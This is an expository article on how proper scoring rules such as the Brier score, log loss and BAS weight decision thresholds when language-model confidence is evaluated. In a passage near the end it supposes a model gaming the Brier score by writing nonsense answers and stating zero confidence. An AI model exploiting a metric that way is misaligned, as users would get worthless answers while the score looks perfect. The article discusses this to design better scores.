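# Choosing the weighting over decision thresholds when evaluating model confidence

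## Confidence, decisions and the cost of being wrong

An AI system can attach a probability to its output, such as a 90% chance that an answer is correct or a 3% chance that a river will flood tonight. That probability is the model's confidence. To evaluate it, researchers compare many such probabilities with what turned out to be true and summarize the comparison as a score, which developers and buyers use to choose between models. Weather forecasters and statisticians worked out most of these scores decades ago, and language-model researchers adopted them as people began to ask chatbots medical and legal questions. Two reasonable scores can rank the same models in different orders because they give different weights to the decisions that people might make with the probabilities.

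### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it for an answer and either a number from 0 to 100 or a label, from "certain" to "no idea", that the evaluator converts into a probability. This works even when outsiders can reach the model only through text, as in the benchmark in *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026). But the numbers tend to be crude. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct confidence values when sorting a dataset of sentences by sentiment, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. The format of the question also matters. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports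 a rank correlation of only 0.13 between the confidence that five small models gave first as a number and then as a label.

A language model computes a probability for each candidate token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, so an evaluator can also use the probability of the token that carries the answer as the model's confidence. Where these probabilities are unavailable, as in several commercial interfaces, an evaluator can ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree. Another option is to build a separate estimator. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for medical consultation alone. The choice of method hardly matters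 for the theory of scoring, because a score is calculated from only a probability and an outcome.

### What accuracy leaves out

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher, but its error rate is 49 points higher, so gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks first once the penalty for an error exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right answer. Probably few serious uses, if any, would justify a penalty smaller than that.

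Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *UtilityBench* that a slip in a practice algebra problem does little harm, while a wrong medication dose can kill. They had language models rate how bad an error would be on each of 15,000 questions, then used those ratings to score 20 models. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 all answered between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their utility scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.75, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. Part of that difference reflects how well each model refused questions that had no answer, and the harm ratings are uncertain because AI judges set them.

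Accuracy describes a model's overall record. Only a confidence estimate for an individual answer can help a person decide whether to rely on that answer.

### The answer-or-abstain decision

Suppose someone holds a model's answer and must either act on it or abstain, which means giving no answer or passing the case to a person or another system. Call the gain from a right answer g and the loss from a wrong one l, both measured against abstaining, which counts as zero. If the answer is right with probability p, acting on it has the expected value

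p·g − (1 − p)·l.

This is positive when p·g exceeds (1 − p)·l. Solving for p gives the rule: act when

p > l/(g + l) = t.

The decision threshold t is the probability at which acting and not acting are worth the same. Above t, acting is worth more. The cost ratio is the loss divided by the gain, l/g = t/(1 − t), so the threshold and the cost ratio determine each other. Cost ratios of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

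The expected value can also be written as (g + l)(p − t). The first factor is the stake, which measures how much the decision matters. The sign of the second factor determines which decision to make. Doubling both the gain and the loss doubles the stake but leaves the threshold t unchanged.

Researchers put the payoffs on different scales. Wu and colleagues give a right answer 1, a wrong one −t/(1 − t) and an abstention 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so at t = 0.75 the scoring is like an exam on which a blank earns 75% credit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. All three scales lead to the same rule at any single threshold, but the choice of scale matters when an evaluator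 adds up results across thresholds.

Abstaining is rarely harmless. A user who gets no answer to an answerable question may have to call customer support, and Lei and colleagues assign a penalty C to that. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −L and a needless refusal −C, then relative to refusing, a right answer gains 1 + C and a wrong one loses L − C, so the threshold is (L − C)/(1 + L). For L = 99, a penalty of C = 2 lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.97. Abstention can still be scored as zero, provided that g and l are measured relative to what happens when the model abstains.

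### A medication answer and a hazard warning

If a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for answering is t = 99/(1 + 99) = 0.99. An answer with a 95% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, a loss equal to the benefit of four right answers. At 99.5%, the expected value is +0.5 and the model should answer. A model whose stated confidence never exceeded 0.98, as Qwen3-32B's didn't in the sentiment test, would never answer.

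Current models have done poorly under far milder penalties. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 how their SimpleQA answers would be scored, at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points per error. All four scored below zero at both thresholds, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

For a hazard warning, p is the probability of the hazard and the action is to issue the warning. A false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a miss carries a penalty of 49. The expected penalty is 1 − p for warning and 49p for staying silent, so the forecaster should warn when 49p exceeds 1 − p, or when p is above 1/(49 + 1) = 0.02. In the notation above, g is 49 (the miss avoided) and l is 1. At a 5% chance of the hazard, the expected penalty is 2.45 for silence and 0.95 for a warning. The forecaster should therefore warn, even though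 19 out of 20 such warnings will be false alarms.

Meteorologists usually write this as a cost-loss model. Protection costs C whether or not the event occurs, an unprotected user loses L if it does, and the best policy is to protect whenever the probability of the event exceeds C/L. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) both state it this way. The hazard case fits this model with C = 1 and L = 50, since protection that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 leaves a net gain of 49.

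Both cases are high-stakes, and their thresholds sit at opposite ends of the scale. What decides the matter is which mistake is the expensive one. With the medicine it is acting, with the hazard it is failing to act. Other uses at the low end are easy to find:

- A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. The example comes from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*.
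- The bridge-monitoring method in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) triggers warnings while the risk is still fairly low, because a collapse typically costs far more than disrupted traffic.
- In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which covers the screening of inputs to AI systems, letting an unsafe input through is a critical failure and blocking a safe one is a lesser loss of usefulness.

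Whether high or low thresholds matter also depends on how the event is worded. A threshold of 0.02 for "there is a hazard" is equivalent to a threshold of 0.98 for "there is no hazard", so an evaluator first has to fix which statement the confidence refers to.

### Calibration, separation and proper scores

The rule "act when p exceeds t" uses the true probability, but a user has only the one the model states. The two agree on average if the model is calibrated. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, define a model as calibrated if, for example, the event happens in 70% of the cases given a probability of 0.7. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove that for a calibrated model the best cut-off on the stated probability is the threshold that the costs imply. If the costs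 change, the user knows where to move the cut-off, a property that *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls immensely useful.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. A model that is right on 28% of questions and always states 28% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust. The model also needs separation (statisticians call it discrimination), which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues found a case close to the 28% example on 842 questions where about 28% of the answers were right. After recalibration, stated confidence had a smaller average calibration error than agreement among sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070). But it mostly stayed near the base rate, and its resolution, a measure of separation, was half that of agreement. An evaluator who looked only at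 calibration would have picked stated confidence, the less useful signal.

A model can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose it assigns 0.99 confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time and 0.95 to answers that are right 40% of the time. It ranks the two groups correctly, but anyone who takes its 0.99 at face value in the medication case will do harm.

A proper scoring rule responds to both properties. Its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one, and it is strictly proper if no other stated probability does as well. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. One example is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and a lower score is better. If the true probability is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while stating 1 gives 0.40,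 so exaggerating confidence improves the expected score.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Because the difference is squared, the expected score is lowest when the model states the true probability. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, and it has the same property. Lower is better for both scores.

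| Stated confidence | Brier score, answer right | Brier score, answer wrong | Log loss, answer right | Log loss, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by stating its true probability of being right. Their penalties for confident errors differ a good deal, however. Raising the confidence on a wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about a fifth to its Brier score and doubles its log loss. If a model is right 90% of the time but states 0.99 for every answer, its expected Brier score is 9% worse and its expected log loss 44% worse than if it had stated 0.90.

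The error rate at a cut-off of 0.5 is also a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. It treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike, so a model can misstate its confidence without penalty as long as it stays on the correct side of 0.5.

### Cost ratios and risk aversion

Wu and colleagues call t a "risk tolerance", which is easily confused with the economic term. In economics, a risk-averse person prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average payment, and sometimes to one with a higher average. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid according to the squared error of her forecast. If she reports 0.75, she gets 93.75 on success and 43.75 on failure, an average of 81.25. If she reports 0.5, she gets 75 for certain. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst reports 0.5,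 so a rule that is proper for someone who maximises average payment is not proper for her.

A cost ratio of 99 involves no extra aversion to risk. The person who applies it still maximises an average, but counts one outcome as very bad. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out expected utility theory, under which utilities already express how much a person values each outcome. Any dislike of gambling with money or years of life is therefore included when she sets g and l, though some philosophers deny that utilities can capture every reasonable attitude to risk. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This does not affect the threshold t, because the zero drops out when g and l are calculated as differences, and the unit cancels in the ratio.

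More risk aversion does not always lead to a more cautious threshold. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) models a decision-maker who gives extra weight to the worst scenarios. If the relative cost of the two kinds of error is the same in every scenario, the best threshold stays the same. If the relative cost varies between scenarios, the threshold can move either way.

### One score for many thresholds

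The right threshold depends on how a model's answer will be used and who bears the consequences. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a firm should send that answer for review if review costs 20% of the loss from a released fault, while a firm whose review costs 40% of that loss should release it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about a recent benchmark that subtracts one point per error and so fixes the threshold at 0.5 for everyone. They note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

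A developer who publishes a single confidence score for a general-purpose model cannot know which of these users will read it, so the score has to combine many decision thresholds. Every proper scoring rule gives those thresholds some weighting, whether or not anyone chose it. This raises the question of how much each threshold should count.

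## Why every proper scoring rule is a weighting over thresholds

For a yes-or-no outcome, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of the losses that users with different thresholds would suffer by acting on the stated confidence, and every such sum is a proper scoring rule. Readers can check most of the proof by hand with a little calculus.

Below, q is the confidence a model states and p is the true probability. The outcome y is 1 if the answer is right (or the event happens) and 0 if not.

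### The loss at one threshold

A user with threshold t who treats q as the true probability acts when q is above t and abstains otherwise, though real users often don't treat q this way. The threshold loss L_t is t for acting when y = 0, 1 − t for abstaining when y = 1, and 0 otherwise. The ratio of the first loss to the second, t/(1 − t), is the one that makes t the optimal threshold. The two losses sum to 1 at every threshold. This scaling is a convention, and a different one would change what the weights mean.

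If she acts, her expected loss is (1 − p)t. If she abstains, it is p(1 − t). The difference is

(1 − p)t − p(1 − t) = t − p,

which gives the familiar rule. A decision on the wrong side costs her an extra |p − t| on average.

Suppose t = 0.9 and the answer has a 95% chance of being right. Acting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and abstaining has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The user acts whether the model states 0.91, 0.95 or 0.99, so all three reports have the same expected loss. L_t is therefore proper, because no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability, but it isn't strictly proper, because every report on the same side of the threshold does equally well. Here the user abstains if q equals t exactly, though either convention works if the evaluator applies it consistently.

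### Adding thresholds together

Suppose three users have thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and all read the same confidence for an answer that is right with probability 0.8. The table gives their expected losses for three possible reported confidences.

| Stated confidence | Loss at t = 0.5 | Loss at t = 0.75 | Loss at t = 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
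| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

The honest report has the lowest total because it has the lowest loss in every column. Counting one user several times would not change that, but a negative count would, because it would reward bad decisions at that user's threshold. The total is not strictly proper, because any report above 0.75 and up to 0.9 also scores 0.33. More thresholds would narrow that range.

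The main criterion in the 2012 speaker-recognition evaluation run by NIST, the US standards agency, was a weighted sum over only two thresholds, as Brümmer and Doddington explain in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013). For a detector that starts from even odds, these thresholds correspond to probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.999.

With a continuous range of thresholds, the sum becomes an integral. Give each threshold a weight ω(t) ≥ 0 and define the score as

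S(q, y) = ∫ L_t(q, y) ω(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The true probability minimises the expected loss at each threshold t, so it also minimises the integral. The score is strictly proper if ω puts positive weight on every interval of thresholds, because any misstated probability then leads to the wrong decision at thresholds that carry weight.

It helps to write out the two outcomes separately. If y = 0, the users who lose are those who acted, meaning those with thresholds below q, and each loses t. If y = 1, the losers are those who abstained, with thresholds of q or more, and each loses 1 − t. So

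S₀(q) = ∫ t ω(t) dt from 0 to q,

S₁(q) = ∫ (1 − t) ω(t) dt from q to 1.

Stating q when the true probability is p changes decisions only for users whose thresholds t lie between p and q. Each of these users loses an extra |p − t| in expectation, so the expected penalty for stating q instead of p is the integral of |p − t| ω(t) over that interval. In the earlier example, stating 0.99 instead of the true 0.90 hurt the model's log loss much more than its Brier score because log loss puts far more weight on thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99.

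For small errors, the penalty is approximately ½ω(p)(q − p)², so a larger weighting at p also means a larger penalty for slight miscalibration near p.

### Why no other proper scores exist

The other half of the theorem starts from a proper score of unknown origin and recovers the weighting. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give a short proof for smooth scores. The expected score of a report q is

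R(p, q) = p S₁(q) + (1 − p) S₀(q).

Propriety requires this to be lowest at q = p, so its slope in q has to be zero there:

p S₁′(p) + (1 − p) S₀′(p) = 0.

Rearranging gives S₀′(p)/p = −S₁′(p)/(1 − p). Call this common value ω(p). The condition holds for every p, so the two halves of the score have the slopes

S₀′(q) = q ω(q) and S₁′(q) = −(1 − q) ω(q).

Integrating these slopes gives back the two integrals above. The slope of the expected loss is (q − p) ω(q), so ω must be nonnegative. If ω were negative near the true probability p, moving q away from p would lower the expected loss, and the score would not be proper.

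Propriety explains why the slopes must take this form. When a model raises its confidence slightly above q, its penalty increases if it is wrong and decreases if it is right. Propriety fixes the ratio of the increase to the decrease at q/(1 − q), which is the cost ratio of a user whose threshold is q. It does not fix the overall size of the two changes, which is given by ω(q).

The slope condition also gives a quick test of whether a scoring rule is proper. If the loss is the absolute error |y − q| raised to a power r, its slopes satisfy the condition only if (1 − q)^(r−2) = q^(r−2) for every q, which requires r = 2. Squared error is therefore the only proper rule in that family.

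The weighting has a second reading. Let H(p) be the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve when the true probability is p, which for a proper score is the loss from reporting p itself:

H(p) = p S₁(p) + (1 − p) S₀(p).

Its slope is S₁(p) − S₀(p), since the remaining terms cancel by the slope condition. Differentiating once more gives −(1 − p)ω(p) − pω(p), so

ω(p) = −H″(p).

For a single threshold t, H rises with slope 1 − t until p reaches t, then falls with slope −t, so the slope drops by 1 at the peak. For any mixture of threshold losses, H is a weighted sum of these tent-shaped functions, and ω gives how much the slope drops at each point.

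This picture also covers scores that aren't smooth. For a fixed report q, the expected score is a straight line in p. At each p, H is the lowest of these lines, so H is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as p rises. ω has weight wherever the slope drops, and a sudden drop gives a point mass, which is a positive amount of weight on a single threshold.

Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, build proper scores from the convex function φ = −H instead. They write the score as φ(y) − φ(q) + φ′(q)(q − y), plus any term that depends only on the outcome. With φ(q) = q², this simplifies to (q − y)², the Brier score. φ(q) = q² − q also gives the Brier score, because adding a straight line to φ doesn't change the score. Taking the second derivative removes that line. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence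 and Risk for Binary Experiments*, therefore prefer to describe scores by their weightings, because two scores with the same weighting are the same even if they are written with different convex functions.

### Conditions and free constants

The theorem needs few assumptions, but the total weight between any two thresholds strictly between 0 and 1 must be finite. The total weight can be infinite near 0 or 1, as it is for log loss, but then the worst penalties are infinite. For example, a model that gives zero probability to something that happens has an infinite log loss but a Brier score of only 1.

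The integrals can start at exactly 0 and 1 only if ∫ t(1 − t) ω(t) dt is also finite. This holds exactly when the score has a best possible value for each outcome, instead of rewarding certainty without limit. A weighting that grows like 1/t near zero meets the condition, but one that grows like 1/t² does not. When the condition fails, the integrals have to start from some point strictly between 0 and 1. Buja and colleagues knew of no proposed score that fails it.

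Each score has only one weighting ω, which determines the score up to two constants, one added whenever y = 1 and the other whenever y = 0. Adding these constants doesn't change the slopes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, choose them so that a fully confident, correct forecast has zero loss. Multiplying a score by a positive number multiplies ω by the same number and doesn't change rankings.

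Two flood models that forecast the same nights are scored on the same outcomes, so the constants cannot affect which one ranks first. When language models answer questions in their own words, the outcomes are whether each model's own answers are right. These can differ between models, so the constants can affect the ranking.

### The weightings of familiar scores

Setting ω = 2 in the two integrals gives

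S₀(q) = ∫ 2t dt = q² and S₁(q) = ∫ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − q)²,

which is the Brier score. With ω = 1/(t(1 − t)), one factor cancels in each integral. S₀ becomes the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to q, or −ln(1 − q), and S₁ becomes the integral of 1/t from q to 1, or −ln q. That is log loss. A point mass of 2 at t = ½ charges 2 × ½ = 1 for any confidence on the wrong side of one half, which is classification error.

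| Score | Weighting ω(t) | Loss if y = 1 | Loss if y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | point mass of 2 at ½ | 1 if q ≤ ½, else 0 | 1 if q > ½, else 0 |
| Brier score | 2 | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) |
| Boosting loss | ½ · (t(1 − t))^(−3/2) | √((1 − q)/q) | √(q/(1 − q)) |
| Asymmetric rule | 1/(1 − t) | 1 − q | −ln(1 − q) − q |

Buja and colleagues derived the fourth row by rewriting the training objective of boosting as a score for probabilities. Boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The last row comes from Brümmer and Doddington, apart from a factor of 2, and has the same weighting as BAS, the 2026 score for language models.

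Some papers omit a factor of 2 when they relate the Brier score to the threshold loss. Buja and colleagues list the weighting of squared error as 1, and Flores and colleagues state that the Brier score equals the uniform average of the threshold loss. With penalties of t and 1 − t, that average is half the Brier score, because the integral of t from 0 to q is q²/2. The missing factor doesn't change rankings by the Brier score alone, but it matters when adding the Brier score to another score or comparing how much weight two scores put on the same range of thresholds.

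Compared this way, log loss and the Brier score differ widely. Log loss puts a total weight of 2.3 on the thresholds in each of three cost-ratio ranges: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000. These weights are equal because log loss has a constant weighting on the log-odds scale, ln(t/(1 − t)). For the Brier score, the three weights are 0.82, 0.16 and 0.018. Only 1% of its total weight lies above a threshold of 0.99, the range that includes the medication example.

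Classification error depends only on whether a probability is above or below one half. *Every pooling rule has its world* describes a case where two sources put the probability of a "yes" at 0.3 and 0.8. Among its formulas for combining them, a plain average gives 0.55, and a rule that treats the sources as independent ways for the event to happen gives 0.86. Both results are above one half, so classification error scores them the same whatever the outcome. If the answer is "no", log loss is 0.80 for the first and 1.97 for the second.

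### The Beta family

Most of these weightings belong to one family with two adjustable numbers, which Buja and colleagues modelled on the Beta distribution from statistics:

ω(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting α and β both to 0 gives log loss, and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score apart from its factor of 2. Boosting loss sets both to −½. As α and β grow together, the weight concentrates around one half and the score approaches classification error. The asymmetric rule has α = 1 and β = 0. Brümmer and Doddington use parameters that are each higher by 1 for the same family, so their log loss is (1, 1) and their Brier score is (2, 2), which is likely to confuse anyone who copies parameters from one paper to the other.

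Unequal values of α and β move the weight towards one end. When both are positive, the average threshold under the weighting is α/(α + β). Buja and colleagues set this average equal to the target threshold c, so α/β equals the cost ratio. The sum α + β controls the spread, because the variance is c(1 − c)/(α + β + 1). For a target of 0.9, the pair (9, 1) has a standard deviation of 0.09 and the pair (90, 10) has one of 0.03. As the sum grows without bound, all the weight concentrates at the target.

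The pair (9, 1), scaled so that its total weight is 1, has the weighting 9t⁸. An answer given with confidence q has a loss of 0.9q¹⁰ if it is wrong and 0.1 − q⁹ + 0.9q¹⁰ if it is right. A wrong answer at 50% confidence has a loss below 0.001, because the weighting puts almost no weight on the thresholds low enough for someone to have acted on it. The loss for the same mistake rises to 0.31 at 90% confidence and 0.81 at 99%. The penalty for underconfidence is much smaller, at about 0.1 for a right answer given with 50% confidence.

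A weighting whose average is at the target can still be heaviest elsewhere. For example, 9t⁸ has an average of 0.9 but is heaviest at t = 1. Buja and colleagues also describe a version that places the peak, (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), at the target. With α = 10 and β = 2, the peak is at 0.9 and the average is 0.83. The two versions agree once α and β are large. An evaluator using a broad weighting near either end of the scale should plot the curve before relying on its stated target.

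The medication threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a cost ratio of 99, which suggests the pair (99, 1). This pair puts about 63% of the weight above 0.99 and almost none below 0.9.

### Who found it

Several fields reached parts of this result separately. In weather forecasting, ECMWF, the European centre for medium-range forecasts, credits Allan Murphy's 1966 work with linking forecast scores to the value of a forecast averaged over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1. In the cost-loss model with an unprotected loss of 1 and a protection cost of t, a user's expense always equals t·y, the expense with perfect foresight, plus the threshold loss L_t. Averaged over all t from 0 to 1, the expense is half of y plus half of the Brier score. The forecaster cannot affect how often the event happens, so a lower Brier score means a lower average expense.

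In the same year, psychologists working on exams derived the slope condition. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (2025 online; first published 1966) wanted students to state how sure they were of each answer and to gain nothing by bluffing. For questions with two possible answers, they derived the necessary and sufficient condition for a scoring system to reward honesty, and a method for generating a practically unlimited number of such systems, some symmetric and some not.

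Savage extended the theory in 1971. According to Flores and colleagues, he interpreted the variable inside the integral as a rate of substitution, the exchange rate between the two penalties. In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), Schervish recognised that the integral runs over two-way decisions with different cost ratios. He proved the result in its most general form, including that essentially every proper score has such a representation. In 2005, Shen and her colleagues interpreted the weights as a statement of which thresholds matter to the evaluator.

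Philosophers have also applied the theorem to a dispute over what makes one measure of accuracy better than another. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) imagines someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and doesn't yet know whether she will have to decide about an umbrella, a drive or a bet. She can judge her belief by its expected loss over the decisions she may face, and by the theorem this gives a proper score. Levinstein concludes that no single score is correct for everyone and that any proper score could be right for somebody. People who want a purely intellectual standard of accuracy will not accept judging beliefs by their use in decisions, but an evaluator who publishes scores to help people make decisions has little reason to object.

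### More than two possible outcomes

The theorem depends on having only two outcomes. With two outcomes, there are two kinds of error and therefore one cost ratio, so a single threshold t describes the whole decision. With three possible diagnoses and one treatment for each, there are six kinds of error and five independent cost ratios, and a user's choice no longer depends on whether one probability passes one threshold. With ten diagnoses, there are 89 such ratios.

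Gneiting and Raftery (2004) characterise proper scores for far more general outcomes than binary ones. Each score still corresponds to a concave function H, which is now a surface over all possible sets of probabilities. With two outcomes, H is a curve over a single probability, and every such concave curve is a weighted sum of tent-shaped functions, one for each threshold. Concave surfaces in higher dimensions can't be built this way from a family of functions indexed by a single number.

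An evaluator can still treat each class as its own yes-or-no question and add up the binary scores. The result is proper, and the usual many-class versions of the Brier score and log loss are sums of this kind. For log loss, each class gets the weighting 1/t. Other proper scores don't split this way. The spherical score, for example, divides the probability of the true class by the Euclidean length of the probability vector, so the classes can't be scored separately.

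The theorem applies in full to language models answering open questions, which have no fixed list of possible answers, if the evaluator asks for the probability that the model's answer is correct. That answer is either right or wrong, so p, q and t are single numbers again. The evaluator loses information about the answers the model rejected, but a user deciding whether to rely on the given answer seldom needs it.

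Because the model also chooses the answer, it can improve its Brier score by answering badly. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, while writing obvious nonsense and stating 0 would give a perfect score of 0. The score rewards honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but not the quality of that answer. Likewise, a model that is right 28% of the time and always says 28% has the same Brier score, 0.20, as a model that is right 72% of the time and always says 72%.

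Shuford and colleagues met this situation in exams where students supply the answer, and found that a minor modification of the score was enough. One modification that works changes only the free constant for a right answer and keeps the weighting the same. If a user gains 1 − t from acting on a right answer, loses t from acting on a wrong one, and gets zero from abstaining, her utility is (1 − t)y − L_t. Averaging this over thresholds with the Brier weighting gives accuracy minus the Brier score. An honest model's expected score is then p² for an answer that is right with probability p, so the best answer has an expected score of 0.36 and nonsense has zero. The two models above score 0.08 and 0.52.

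Log loss weights thresholds near zero so heavily that the gain from acting on a right answer is infinite. An evaluator who wants to give this credit has to leave out the lowest thresholds or choose another weighting.

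## What equal weight means depends on the unit of utility

An evaluator who doesn't know who will use a model's confidence may decide to count every threshold equally, but this still involves choosing a weighting. Two research groups counted thresholds equally for the same answer-or-abstain decision and got different scores, BAS and the Brier score. The groups agreed on when a model should answer and differed only in the units they used for payoffs.

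### Two even averages of one decision

At threshold t, BAS uses payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, as in a prompt that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025. Wu and colleagues assume that a user acts whenever the stated confidence q is at least t, and they average the user's payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each equal weight.

Only users with thresholds up to q act, and everyone else gets 0. If the answer is right, each user who acts gains 1, so the average is q. If it is wrong, each of them loses t/(1 − t), and the average is

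−∫ t/(1 − t) dt = q + ln(1 − q), with t running from 0 to q.

BAS is the mean of these values over all questions, and higher is better. A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap the stated confidence at 0.9999.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same prompt but rescales the payoffs to stay between −1 and 1, for use as a reward in training a model to state its confidence. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. The decision rule doesn't change, because answering has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, which exceeds 2t − 1 exactly when p is above t. But the equal-weight average over t is now 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Both equal y − (y − q)², so the mean over all questions is accuracy minus the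 Brier score.

| Stated confidence | BAS, answer right | BAS, answer wrong | Accuracy minus Brier, answer right | Accuracy minus Brier, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | −8.21 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues have used both kinds of scale. In their 2026 paper, abstaining earns t, and an even average of the payoffs over thresholds ranks models exactly as accuracy minus the Brier score does. An even average of the payoffs in their 2025 prompt gives BAS.

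### Density times stake

The threshold loss L_t explains the difference. The payoff behind BAS equals

y − L_t/(1 − t),

which is easy to check case by case. A user who acts on a right answer has no threshold loss and gets 1. If she abstains from a right answer, L_t is 1 − t and she gets 1 − 1 = 0. If she acts on a wrong one, L_t is t and she gets −t/(1 − t). The first term, y, doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so an even average over t weights the threshold losses by ω(t) = 1/(1 − t). BAS is therefore accuracy minus the asymmetric rule, which has this weighting. The rescaled payoffs subtract 2L_t at every threshold, so their even average has ω(t) = 2, the weighting of the Brier score.

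The factor 1/(1 − t) is the stake, meaning the gain from a right answer plus the loss from a wrong one. Under BAS's payoffs, a user gains 1 or loses t/(1 − t), so the stake is 2 at a threshold of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Under the rescaled payoffs, the user gains 2 − 2t or loses 2t, so the stake is 2 at every threshold. BAS therefore weights a user at 0.99 fifty times as heavily as a user at 0.5, while the Brier score weights them equally.

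The choice of unit doesn't matter for a single user, because it doesn't affect her threshold. But an average over users adds utilities measured in each person's own unit, so the choice of units determines how much each person's decisions count.

The general rule follows in a few steps. A decision with stake b and threshold t has a loss of b·t from acting wrongly and a gain of b(1 − t) from acting rightly, so the cost of a bad decision is b·L_t. Adding up many decisions gives

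ω(t) = f(t) · b̄(t),

where f is the density of thresholds and b̄(t) is the average stake among decisions with threshold t. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, derived this for classifiers with uncertain costs. He noted that the weighting reduces to the density alone if the stake and the threshold are independent of each other.

If f counts users instead of decisions, the evaluator also has to multiply by the number of decisions each user makes. An evaluator who thinks some people's losses matter more than others' also multiplies by a welfare weight. When these factors vary together among users with the same threshold, the evaluator has to use the average of their product.

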